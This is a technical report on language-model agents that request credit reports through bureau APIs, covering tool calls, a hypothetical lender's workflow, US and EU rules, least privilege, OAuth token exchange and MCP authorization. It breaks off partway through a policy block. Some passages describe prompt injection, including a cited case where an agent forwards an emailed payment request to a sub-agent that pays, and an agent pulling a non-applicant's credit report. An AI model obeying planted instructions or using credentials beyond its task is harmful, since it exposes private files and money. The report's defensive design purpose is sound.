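# Language-Model Agents That Query Credit Bureaus and Other External APIs: Permissions, Bad Data, Audit Trails and Human Review

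## How a language-model agent obtains and uses a credit report

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. In each round, the model reads the text so far and chooses an action, and ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next round. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or takes a final action. Agents suit work that draws on several sources of information, such as lending. The lender has the application form but gets the applicant's borrowing history from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records and sells reports and scores to lenders.

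Lenders' software fetched credit reports long before language models existed. It uses an application programming interface (API), which defines how one program can request data from another. *What Is a Credit Bureau API?* (2026), published by Lendflow, which sells such connections, defines a credit bureau API as one that lets a company's software send a request and get back a report that its systems can read. An agent can use the same API, but a conventional program requests a report when a rule written by a programmer tells it to, whereas an agent does so when a model reads an application and produces text that requests one. Nobody has specified in advance exactly when the agent will make that request.

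### The tool-calling loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot query a credit bureau on its own. The software around it, which developers call the harness, lets it do so by offering tools. A tool is an operation that the model may request and that ordinary software then performs.

Suppose a lender wants its agent to fetch credit reports. A developer first writes a description of the tool, with its name, a sentence on its purpose and the arguments it needs. The harness places this description in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output, next to the lender's instructions and the loan application. The model can then write a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. An invented example:

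```
{"tool": "get_credit_report",
 "arguments": {"application_id": "A-1042"}}
```

At this stage nothing has happened outside the model. The harness recognises the format, checks that the tool exists and that the argument makes sense, and builds the real API request. It takes the applicant's name and Social Security number from the application file. It also attaches an access token, a credential that shows the bureau what the sender may do. The model has no need to see the token, and a careful developer keeps it out of the context. The bureau checks the token and answers, and the harness copies the answer into the context, here cut down to a single account:

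```
{"status": "ok",
 "report_date": "2026-10-05",
 "score": 684,
 "accounts": [{"type": "auto loan",
               "balance": 11200,
               "monthly_payment": 390,
               "status": "open"}]}
```

The model now processes the report as text, like the rest of its input, and generates the next step, which may be another call, a question for the applicant or a draft letter.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the same sequence. It defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit information, so looking something up counts as much as paying someone. It also points out that the person who wants the task done, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives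 the request may all be separate parties. In lending, these are the applicant, the model, the lender's harness and the bureau. The bureau receives a valid token from a lender it knows, but it cannot see why the model requested this particular report.

For a long time, every service defined its own way of describing tools and returning results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages through which AI applications find and call outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The AI application contains connectors, called clients, that exchange these messages with servers, which are programs that offer data or functions such as a credit-report lookup (Model Context Protocol documentation, 2025).

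In November 2025, Carrington Labs (2025), an Australian credit-analytics company, announced an MCP server through which a lender's agents can obtain the outputs of credit-risk models that the company builds for that lender. The company called the server the first of its kind, but it is the only source for that claim.

### What a credit report contains

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate the American credit reporting market. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy organisation, names them as the nationwide consumer reporting agencies under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports. Banks, card issuers and other lenders supply most of the data by sending these bureaus regular updates on customers' accounts, which the bureaus match to individuals and file.

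The largest part of a report is a list of tradelines, one for each loan or credit card. Each tradeline gives details such as the balance, the monthly payment due and whether the borrower has paid on time. According to Lendflow, a consumer credit API also returns inquiries and public records, such as bankruptcies. An American credit report does not normally include the person's income, so a lender that wants to compare someone's debts with their income must get the income figure elsewhere, usually from the application and its supporting documents.

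A credit score is a number that a statistical model computes from the report to rank borrowers by the risk that they will fall behind on payments. The best-known American scores are FICO and VantageScore, both of which usually run from 300 to 850. A person has several scores, because the scoring companies publish different versions and the bureaus hold different data. The Which? article *New Experian credit score shake-up* reports that British agencies also hold different data and give different scores, and that British lenders base their decisions on the detailed information in the report rather than on the score alone. An agent that reads only the score would therefore miss much of the information lenders use, but reading the whole report gives it many more entries to get wrong.

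Each request for a report is also recorded as an inquiry. A soft inquiry, which does not affect the person's score, occurs when people look at their own report and often when a lender first estimates what it might offer. A hard inquiry, which a lender makes for a credit application, can lower the score. According to CRS, another seller of credit data connections, mortgage lenders make a soft inquiry when they prequalify a borrower and a hard one when they examine the application in full. Both kinds require a permissible purpose, which is a reason that United States law accepts for obtaining someone's report.

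Requesting a credit report can lower the applicant's score if the request counts as a hard inquiry, even though a software developer would see it as a read-only lookup. If the tool description leaves the kind of inquiry to the model, one word in a tool call determines whether the score can fall. The harness may also cause an unnecessary second hard inquiry if it repeats a call after a slow response.

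### A lender with 10,000 applications a month

A hypothetical American lender receives 10,000 applications for personal loans each month, or about 480 every working day. For each one, its agent reads the application and requests a credit report. The agent then sends the list of accounts and the applicant's income to a small program in ordinary code, which adds up the monthly debt payments and divides the total by monthly income. The lender declines anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. The agent reads the resulting percentage, then drafts a recommendation to approve or decline and a letter to the applicant.

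Code is better suited to the division because it gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, and anyone can check the formula. A language model would usually get the answer right too, but across 10,000 applications even a low error rate could produce some wrong results.

One applicant will serve as the example throughout. She earns $5,000 a month, so the lender's limit for her is $2,000 in monthly debt payments:

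$2,000 ÷ $5,000 = 40%

Each $50 of monthly payments raises her ratio by one percentage point, so the $390 car loan payment in the invented response above adds 7.8 points. The program calculates the ratio from the payments the bureau reports and the income on her application, and it cannot check whether either figure is true.

Real lenders look at the score, missed payments and how long someone has held credit, and many have exceptions to their own rules. The single threshold is a useful simplification because the reader can see immediately whether an error in the data would have changed the outcome.

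### What the bureaus offer through AI systems in 2026

The bureaus announced many AI products in 2026, but most of those already available are for consumers who want to see their own data, not for lenders like this one. The two uses differ even when the data are the same. A consumer who misreads their own score in a chat window may be misinformed or make a bad choice, but they have not yet been refused credit.

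In March Experian launched a ChatGPT app in Britain that compared credit scores by postcode, using aggregated and anonymised data. In August it upgraded the app so that British users who connected their Experian account could see their own score. The score appears in a display that Experian controls. Unlike the tool-calling loop, this design keeps the score from the AI model, according to Experian, so the model neither receives it nor uses it to write answers. If Experian's account is accurate, the model cannot misstate the user's score.

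Experian's connection to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, seems to work differently. The Paypers (2026), a trade publication, reports that American users who link their Experian account can ask questions in ordinary language and get personalised answers about their FICO credit rating and the factors behind it. The FICO Score 8, a widely used version of the score, stays on Experian's own website and app. The personalised answers suggest, but do not confirm, that at least some of the user's credit information reaches the model. *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google listed Experian among 14 new apps in September without stating which markets, accounts or subscription tiers qualify, so it is unclear how many people can use the connection.

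Some consumer products come closer to lending. In June, Experian (2026) released a ChatGPT app in which Americans can explore personal-loan options. In August it added one for comparing credit cards, though offers matched to the user's credit profile are available only on Experian's own site. In September, Experian (2026) announced an "AI-enabled decisioning engine" for its consumer marketplace. The engine applies lenders' own underwriting criteria to match the marketplace's more than 90 million members with offers they are likely to qualify for. Finding someone a likely offer still falls short of deciding their application, and a decision engine need not contain a language model that chooses its own tool calls.

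For lenders, the most relevant announcement is the Agent Operating System, which Experian (2026) presented on 2 June. Experian describes it as a layer within its existing data and analytics platform where its own agents can work with those of clients and partner companies on tasks such as fraud checks and loan approvals. The company promises access control, audit trails, monitoring and human validation of complex or high-impact decisions, which are roughly the controls the invented lender would need. But the release contains no test results, and the only adopter it names is ServiceNow, a business-software company that joined as first partner. Experian planned to give early adopters access later in the year.

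By September there was some evidence of use. Gillin (2026), in *Experian expands into AI agents with ServiceNow partnership*, reports that early adopters primarily use the model risk management service. Such services help a company document, test and monitor its existing models, so their adoption does not show that agents now approve loans on Experian's platform. Gillin also relays assurances from Vijay Mehta, Experian's chief AI officer, that a common gateway controls the agents' traffic and that each agent receives only the minimum access. These arrangements are sensible, but only an outside test could establish whether they work as he describes.

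TransUnion's product is further from the worked case. In March TransUnion (2026) announced an Analytics Orchestrator Agent, built with Google's Gemini models, that turns a question in ordinary language into a series of analytical steps and the code to run them. The company claims this will cut analyses from weeks to hours or minutes. Its own data scientists were then using the agent, and customers were to get it "in the coming months", though The Paypers observed that TransUnion gave no specific date. TransUnion presents the agent as a tool for credit analytics rather than a way to decide on individual applications.

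The parts of the hypothetical lender's system exist, and bureaus are selling or preparing to sell several of them. Neither Experian's June release nor TransUnion's names a lender whose agent requests reports and drafts refusals on live applications. Some lenders may well run such agents without announcing it.

### How the case can go wrong

An error can occur before any data arrive, because the model may copy the wrong application number into its call and request the report of someone unconnected to the loan. The bureau will probably return the report, since the lender's token is valid. The lender's system then holds a stranger's borrowing history, and the request has possibly put a hard inquiry on the stranger's file, neither of which any later step in the process can undo.

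A permitted request can also return wrong data. Suppose the report still shows the car loan, with its $390 monthly payment, as open although the applicant has paid it off. This is a silent error, a result that looks successful and plausible but is wrong. If the applicant earns $5,000 a month and has a true debt-to-income ratio of 35%, the ratio now appears to be 42.8%, which is above the limit. The refusal is a mistake even though the code calculates the ratio correctly, the model follows the lender's rule, and the letter is clear.

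Suppose the applicant complains three months later. The lender still has the letter and the agent's recommendation, but the harness kept no copy of the report as the model received it, and the bureau has since updated its file. The bureau may have sent a wrong entry, the harness may have dropped a line that marked the loan as repaid, or the model may have passed the wrong list to the calculator. The lender cannot tell which of these faults occurred, and each needs a different fix.

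A lender might have an employee sign off every refusal, much as the Model Context Protocol recommends that a human be able to deny the model's tool calls. This review is unlikely to catch a mistake if the employee sees only the recommendation and the figure of 42.8%. The figure is above the rule's 40% limit, she has nothing to check it against, and she has dozens more files to clear before the end of the day. She approves the refusal, and the applicant gets the same letter that would have been sent without a reviewer.

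## Deciding which steps the agent may perform

The lender in the worked case can assign each of the nine steps in an application to the language model, ordinary code or an employee. The steps are reading the documents, choosing the type of credit report, requesting it, extracting the figures, computing the ratio, applying the 40% rule, recommending an outcome, writing the letter and sending it.

To decide who or what should perform a step, the lender can ask whether it could undo the step if something went wrong, whether the step affects the applicant's rights, and whether a fixed rule could do it as well as a model. If a rule is enough, the lender should use code, because a model would only add a chance of error. If the step involves reading or writing that no rule can handle, a model can do it as long as someone can catch a mistake before it reaches the applicant. An employee should make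 any judgement that affects the applicant's rights and that no rule can settle.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners similar advice. Its framework of 4 November 2026 suggests that they classify a system by the consequences of a failure, the agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* also lists reversibility among the factors that should determine how closely people are involved.

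### The nine steps

Reading documents is the best use of the model, because payslips and bank statements come in many layouts and the lender can correct a misreading if it keeps the originals. But a misreading can still change the outcome. The example applicant has an income of $5,000 and debt payments of $1,750, a ratio of 35%. If the model reads her income as $4,000, the ratio becomes 43.75% and she fails the rule. The model should return each figure with its place in the document, so that code can compare it with the application form and send any mismatch to an employee.

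Choosing the report type doesn't require interpreting text, because the lender knows in advance when it wants a soft inquiry and when it wants a hard one. A programmer can write that rule in code. The lender cannot undo a request after sending it, so code should also send the request, once per application, using the identity in the file.

The bureau returns its data in labelled fields, so code can extract the monthly payments, whereas a model might drop an account or invent one. The model can flag free text for an employee, such as a borrower's note disputing an entry. Code already computes the ratio and can also apply the 40% rule, which is a simple comparison.

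In the system as first described, the agent drafts a recommendation. Once code has applied the rule, that recommendation can add something only if it differs from the rule's result. In that case, the model has either made a mistake or used information that the rule ignores, such as a letter showing that a loan has been repaid. An employee needs to see that letter and the account it concerns more than the model's recommendation.

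The letter must give the reasons that the code or the employee actually applied. Code should insert those reasons and the figures, and the model can word the rest. The lender can correct the draft until it goes out, but by the time it corrects a wrong refusal, the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. An employee should therefore release each refusal. A mistaken approval can also do harm, but the lender can often catch it before paying out the loan.

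| Step | Can the lender undo it? | Does it affect the applicant's rights? | Can a fixed rule do it as well? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents | Yes, from the originals | Indirectly, through the income figure | No, layouts vary | Model; an employee resolves mismatches |
| Choose report type | Yes, until the request goes out | Yes, a hard inquiry can lower the score | Yes | Code |
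| Request report | No | Yes, it opens a private file | Yes | Code |
| Extract figures from report | Yes | Indirectly, through the debt figure | Yes, for labelled fields | Code; the model flags free text |
| Compute ratio | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Code |
| Apply 40% rule | Yes, until the letter goes out | Yes | Yes | Code |
| Recommend | Yes, until the letter goes out | Yes | Only in ordinary cases | Code; an employee decides exceptions, with evidence from the model |
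| Write letter | Yes, until it goes out | Yes, it gives the reasons | Partly | Code inserts reasons and figures; the model words the rest |
| Send letter | No | Yes | Yes, after release | Code, once an employee has released any refusal |

### A fixed workflow or an agent

With so much of the work in code, the lender may not need an agent. In a fixed workflow, a program runs the steps in order and calls the model as a function, for example to extract an income figure from a payslip. The model has no tools and does not choose which calls to make. Programmers can list the possible paths in advance and test each one. The design also limits the harm from prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its data as if it were an instruction. A hidden instruction in an uploaded document could still falsify the income figure, but it could not make the model request someone's credit report.

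The workflow cannot handle cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the applicant whose report still lists the repaid car loan attaches a letter from the lender confirming the repayment. Unless a programmer included a step to compare such letters with the report, the workflow computes a ratio of 42.8% and prepares a refusal. An agent could read the letter, find the matching account and ask her for proof of the final payment. It could then give an employee both ratios, 42.8% with the loan and 35% without it.

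The tradeoff is that an agent is less predictable. It might ask one applicant for a missing document but not ask another with the same finances, so only the first gets a chance to correct an error. An agent is also harder to test. If it makes five calls, each to one of four tools, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, not counting differences in what it writes in each call.

Whether the agent's flexibility justifies its drawbacks depends largely on how many applications need it. If one in 20 of the lender's 480 daily applications is an exception, employees have 24 to handle. At 20 minutes each, that is eight hours of work, and the lender could reasonably hire one person instead of building an agent. If 30% are exceptions, employees have 144 to handle, which takes 48 hours of work a day, and an agent that prepares the files makes more sense. These rates are invented, but a lender can measure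 its own from a month of past applications.

A sensible compromise is to run the fixed workflow on every application and start an agent only when an exception occurs. The agent can search the file, ask the applicant for a document and pass the case to an employee. If it needs a new credit report, it can propose a request that code allows or refuses. The agent cannot waive the 40% rule or send a letter. By the OCC's reasoning, an agent limited this way could be less risky than a fixed workflow that mails refusals automatically.

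### Language models as underwriters

A more ambitious lender might drop the 40% rule and let the model judge the whole application. The model could take into account savings, a recent promotion and a long record of paying on time, which a single ratio leaves out. But it could also use information that should not affect the decision.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests for this in mortgage decisions. The researchers vary whether the applicant has a name associated with Black Americans, and they force the model to answer with a single letter, A for approval or B for denial. They record how strongly the model favours its answer as well as the answer itself. Before a language model produces its next piece of text, it computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate. The study's measure of confidence is the difference between two of these scores:

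M = logit(A) − logit(B)

A positive M means the model favours approval. When A and B are the only possible answers, an M of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of approval and an M of 0.5 to 62%. Suppose two applicants who differ only in name receive these two values. An audit that only counted the model's preferred answers would find no difference between them, because the model favours approving both. If both applications were slightly weaker, the model might refuse one applicant and not the other.

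The researchers therefore use regressions to look for bias in both the decision and the margin. The regressions let the effect of a Black name vary by credit-score band, and they control for income, location, loan amount and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Overall, the researchers find that the model's outputs are fair but its internals are biased. A lender that audits only approvals and refusals could miss this internal bias, which a new prompt or model version might bring into the decisions.

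The simulations in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) cover loan approval and interest rates. In the simplest one, the prompt contains an applicant's credit score and race, and the researchers change only the race. Few real applications would state race so plainly, but names and addresses can hint at it, and a model given the whole file receives both. A lender could test its own system the same way, using pairs of invented files that differ only in the name.

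A lender also needs the model to treat like cases alike. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) measured this in judicial decisions, not loans. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters a model's output, to zero, but this was not enough to make the models consistent. Average inconsistency across the 15 models was over 15%, and 14 of them showed significant unfairness. These figures do not measure how often a loan decision would change, and newer models may do better.

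A lender could test whether a model can predict who will repay by using past loans with known outcomes, but it would have no repayment record for the people it refused. Until the lender has good evidence on its own system's accuracy, consistency and bias, it would do better to keep the rule in code and give the exceptions to an employee.

### Which supervisory regimes cover the system

In the United States, the steps an agent may perform depend partly on the kind of lender using it. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from relying on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition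 excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving.

In the worked case, the guidance seems to cover neither the ratio, which is simple arithmetic, nor the 40% limit, which is a deterministic rule, nor the language model, which is generative AI. The guidance would probably cover a credit score if the lender used one to decide, because a score is a statistical estimate. It might also cover the 40% rule if the lender had derived that threshold from a statistical study of defaults.

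The same footnote tells banks to let their existing risk management and governance practices guide the controls on systems the guidance leaves out. The guidance sets no enforceable standards and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, agrees that the old framework did not suit language models but criticizes the agencies for removing it without a replacement.

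The OCC's November framework fills part of that gap for the banks it supervises. It adds no new requirements, but Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists real-time credit decisioning among the uses that examiners may look at more closely. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest is for systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest is for systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. The lender's system handles customers' financial data, so it almost certainly belongs above the lowest tier. The more of the nine steps the agent performs alone, the closer the system comes to the highest.

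In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks to map their use of AI in lending. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state regulators supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for AI examinations. Nonbank lenders fall outside these frameworks, but consumer credit law still applies to them.

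The three federal agencies have also promised to ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, said the request for information would come "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned in July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. The FDIC has published its own request that mentions agentic AI, but that request concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

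A lender that assesses people in the European Union faces more specific rules. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* lists the resulting duties, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. These duties apply from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to this date without tying it to the completion of technical standards, so companies should not plan on a further delay.

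Moving the final decision into code would probably not take the system out of this category. The Polish Dziennik.pl article *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności* explains that a chatbot falls outside the category if it only explains terms and takes no part in the formal assessment, while a score that a credit bureau supplies to a bank can fall inside it. A model that reads the income figure used in the ratio seems to take part in the assessment. Data protection law already restricts credit decisions made solely by automated means.

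According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender that launched a fixed workflow in 2027 and let an agent choose its own bureau requests a year later would struggle to argue that the change was minor.

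## Writing permissions for a credit-bureau call

The agent that handles the lender's exceptions sometimes needs a credit report that isn't in the file yet. The fixed workflow normally makes the soft inquiry, but it stops before doing so if, for example, the income on a payslip doesn't match the income on the form. The agent sorts out the mismatch and proposes a request to the bureau, and ordinary code allows or refuses that request. The code needs a precise rule, because a bureau that recognises the lender's access token has little reason to refuse it.

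### What a valid token leaves open

An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority to make a particular call. The token shows the bureau who is making the request (authentication), but not whether the lender should be making it (authorization). Surapani and colleagues warn against treating one as proof of the other.

In the worked case, the authority to see a credit report starts with the applicant. By applying, she gives the lender a reason to look at her borrowing, but only for this loan. The lender assigns her application to the agent, which may pass a smaller task, such as comparing a repayment letter with the accounts in the report, to a sub-agent (a second model run). The bureau is last in the chain and has to act on whatever information reaches it.

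Authority should narrow at each handover, from one loan application to one task within it, but the token often widens it instead. If the lender has a single credential for its whole account, the request that reaches the bureau can be used to open the file of anyone in the bureau's records. Surapani and colleagues call this authority drift, meaning that the permission at the end of the chain is broader, or harder to trace, than the one originally given.

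### A report on someone who never applied

Suppose the example applicant, whose credit file still lists the repaid car loan, uploads a copy of her application for that loan. Her brother co-signed the loan, so the copy also shows his name, address and Social Security number. The lender's developers have given the agent a tool that accepts any person's details. The model produces a plan to check whether the brother's report lists the loan as repaid, and writes a tool call with his details in it. The harness attaches the lender's token, and the bureau recognises the lender and returns the brother's report.

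He never applied for anything, and his sister had no right to see his report or to let the lender see it. Security engineers call this failure a confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority for a request that its originator had no right to make. The deputy here is the harness, which held the lender's token and attached it to the request but had no information about whose loan the request was for.

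Nobody attacked the system, but a hidden instruction in an uploaded document could have produced the same call. Surapani and colleagues describe such an attack. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices. The agent reads an email containing a payment request and passes the request to a finance sub-agent without including the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Both the payment service and the bureau checked the credential correctly, but neither had access to the user's original request.

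### Least privilege at five levels

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A developer can apply it to ordinary software by listing the resources the program uses. An agent's needs vary from file to file, so developers are tempted to grant it everything it might use. Surapani and colleagues therefore define least privilege at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether it needs a tool at the current step, the arguments it passes, the data the tool returns, and what a sub-agent inherits.

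The exception agent needs tools to read the application file, write to the applicant and propose a report on her. It does not need a tool that searches the bureau by name, and the harness should not offer one, because models sometimes choose a broader tool than the task needs.

Even a suitable tool may be unnecessary at a given step. If the file already holds a report for this application, code should refuse a new request and direct the agent to the stored copy. This prevents the agent from requesting reports until one happens to put the applicant under the 40% limit.

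A tool that accepted an application number instead of a name and Social Security number would have prevented the brother's case, because the brother has no application. But the model could still write A-1043 instead of A-1042 and fetch a stranger's report. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* discusses the same weakness in what it calls state handles, which are identifiers that a server issues and later receives back as tool arguments. It advises developers to make handles hard to guess, tie each one to an authenticated user, and never treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. The lender can go further by giving the tool no arguments. The harness assigned the application to this run, so it can supply the number itself.

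Limiting the returned data takes more judgement. The 40% rule uses monthly payments, so the model does not need the credit score, the Social Security number or a list of old addresses. But returning only payment amounts would cut too much, because the agent could not match the repayment letter to the car loan. The agent also needs the creditor's name, the account's dates and status, and any note that the borrower disputes the entry.

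A sub-agent should have less access than its parent. The sub-agent that compares the letter with the report can receive only the letter and the one matching account, and no tool for querying the bureau. If it finds that a new report would help, it can tell the parent agent, whose request then goes through the usual checks.

Each of these limits can also block legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues suggest judging such controls by the attacks they stop and also by how often they refuse a proper request, how much delay they add and how much they burden users. This lender can be strict, because a wrongly refused request takes up perhaps 20 minutes of an employee's time, while a wrongly allowed one opens a private file.

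### Turning permissible purpose into code

Both the agent's task and federal law limit which credit reports it may obtain. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, section 1681b of title 15, lists the reasons for which a bureau may supply a report, "under the following circumstances and no other". TransUnion's *Permissible Purpose* repeats the list for the bureau's clients. The most relevant reason here is a credit transaction, which must involve "the consumer on whom the information is to be furnished" and concern an extension of credit to that person or the review or collection of their account. The sister's loan application does not involve her brother in this sense, so it does not give the lender this reason to see his report. It would if they had applied for the new loan together.

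A person's written instructions are another accepted reason. The law is stricter about credit that the consumer did not ask for. Unless the consumer authorises the report, the lender must be making a firm offer of credit, and even then it receives little more than a name, an address and information that does not identify dealings with particular creditors. An agent would have no basis in these provisions for seeking promising borrowers by pulling full reports on people who had not applied.

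The duty falls on the lender as well as the bureau. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may obtain or use a report unless the purpose is permitted and the user has certified it "through a general or specific certification". A general certification can cover many requests, so a lender may have promised only once to request reports for permitted purposes. The bureau needs only "reason to believe" that the lender has a permitted purpose, so its answering a request is weak evidence that the request was lawful.

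The lender can check the facts itself, because its own database holds them. A usable condition has three parts:

```
allow = application is open
        AND person in the request = applicant in the file
        AND inquiry type = type permitted at this stage
```

An application is open from the time the lender receives it until the applicant withdraws it or the lender decides it. After a refusal, no pending loan justifies another request, so an employee who agrees to reconsider should reopen the application first. The second part rules out the brother. The third part is the lender's own rule, since section 1681b does not distinguish between soft and hard inquiries for credit applications.

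All three values must come from the lender's records. If the tool had a "purpose" argument for the model to fill in, the model would have written "credit application" for the brother too. Surapani and colleagues explain that when a rule depends on attributes of a request and the model supplies those attributes, the rule depends on the output it is supposed to control.

All three parts of the condition still hold when someone applies with a stolen identity, because doing so creates an open application in the victim's name. The code can confirm that the file is in an applicant's name, but the lender needs a separate identity check to establish that the person named is the one who applied.

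### What OAuth tokens can express

OAuth is the most widely used standard for giving software limited access to an API. A program requests access from an authorization server, which issues a token that contains or refers to the program's permissions. The lender can run its own authorization server, along with a small credit-report server that sits between the agent and the bureau. The harness then needs a token from the lender to reach the credit-report server, and the credential for the bureau never leaves that server.

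The simplest protection is to make tokens expire quickly. Anyone who steals a token can send requests that look legitimate, so the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage. At one request a second, a thief could request 86,400 private files with a token that lasts a day, and still 900 with one that lasts 15 minutes. A token can also remain valid after its task ends, for instance if the applicant withdraws three minutes after the lender issues a 15-minute token. The credit-report server should therefore check that the application is open on every call instead of relying on the expiry time.

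The lender can also tie each token to one recipient. The server that pays out loans would then reject a token issued for the credit-report server, even if both servers belong to the lender and accept tokens from the same authorization server.

Neither measure records who is acting for whom. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard known as RFC 8693, define a way to trade one token for another that does. The request can include a subject token, for the party on whose behalf the program acts, and an actor token, for the party that will do the acting. If the applicant logged in to the lender's website to apply, her login can supply the first and the agent's own identity the second. The result might contain these fields, simplified from a real token:

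```
{"sub": "applicant-7731",
 "act": {"sub": "exception-agent"},
 "aud": "credit-report-server",
 "scope": "report:soft"}
```

Here "sub" names the applicant, "act" the agent and "aud" the only server that should accept the token. Jones and colleagues call this delegation and contrast it with impersonation, in which the token names only the applicant and the server cannot distinguish the agent from her. Impersonation would be a poor choice in a credit system because the lender's records would make it look as if the applicant had looked up her own report, when the lender's software had requested it to make a decision about her.

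Token exchange also lets the lender narrow access at each step. The standard gives an example of exchanging an incoming token for one that works at a single backend service for one minute. But a token with two scopes for two servers grants both scopes at both servers. A program that needed a soft inquiry through one bureau's server and a hard inquiry through another's would get four rights instead of two, unless it used a separate token for each inquiry.

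The standard leaves several gaps for the lender to close. The actor token is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. Cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel one exchanged for it, which is another reason for short lifetimes. If a sub-agent acts for an agent that acts for the applicant, the token can list earlier actors, but only for information. McGuinness (2026) points out in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token.

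A scope such as "report:soft" still applies to every applicant. Rich Authorization Requests, or RFC 9396, is an extension to OAuth that lets a program describe the access it wants in structured fields. For one application, the details could read:

```
{"type": "credit_report",
 "actions": ["soft_inquiry"],
 "identifier": "A-1042",
 "datatypes": ["open_accounts"]}
```

The authorization server can compare these details with the application file before it issues a token, and the credit-report server can compare them with the call it receives. Surapani and colleagues consider the extension helpful but incomplete, because no token format can determine what a person meant by an instruction such as "triage these tickets". This is less of a problem for the lender than for most users of agents, because its tasks begin with a numbered application and a program can fill in the fields without interpreting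 anyone's instructions.

### Where the Model Context Protocol stops

If the lender connects its agent to the credit-report server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the protocol's authorization rules apply to that connection. The current revision is dated 28 July 2026. *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a product can support the protocol without checking tokens at all. Servers that communicate over the web should follow the rules if they support authorization. Servers that run as a local process and communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from their environment. A lender buying an MCP server should ask which arrangement it uses.

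The web rules, where they apply, require the client, which is the connector on the agent's side, to name the server it wants to reach when it asks for a token. The server must verify that the token was meant for it, and it may not accept or pass on any other token. If the server calls another company's API, it needs a separate token. According to the Model Context Protocol project's list of changes, the client must also keep the credentials that identify it to one authorization server separate from those it uses with another.

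Under the protocol, a client that lacks a scope can receive an error naming the one it needs, then request a new token that combines its old scopes with the new one (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). This spares users repeated interruptions, but permissions accumulate. An agent's client that once obtained a scope for hard inquiries would keep requesting it along with its other scopes. The lender's authorization server should therefore never grant that scope to the exception agent. The credit-report server should also omit it from its published list of scopes, because a client with no other guidance requests everything on the list.

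The protocol also leaves the server to decide whether to allow an individual call. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes alone, without further authorization logic on the server, as a common mistake. For the lender, that logic includes the three-part condition on the application, the person and the inquiry type.

The token's limits do not reach the bureau. A bureau may issue the lender a single API key for its whole account, in which case the credit-report server receives the narrowly limited token but uses the broad key to make the actual request. Surapani and colleagues find that such static keys cannot convey a task's purpose, the person behind it, a time limit or the chain of agents. The lender must then enforce every limit itself before the credit-report server uses the key. No other program should hold a copy of the key, because that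 program could query the bureau without going through the checks. If the bureau offers separate credentials for soft and hard inquiries, the lender should use them so that a bug in the soft-inquiry code cannot trigger a hard inquiry and lower someone's score.

Some lenders buy reports through an intermediary. Under the U.S. Code (2023), a company that obtains reports for resale must tell the bureau who the end user is and each permissible purpose for which it supplies the report. The bureau then knows which lender will receive the report, but it still has no access to the lender's application file.

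### A complete policy

The lender's rules for its bureau requests fit on one page. This version uses a simple invented notation, and a developer would translate it into code on the credit-report server.

```
every request:
  application: open, and assigned to this run
  person: the applicant named in the application file
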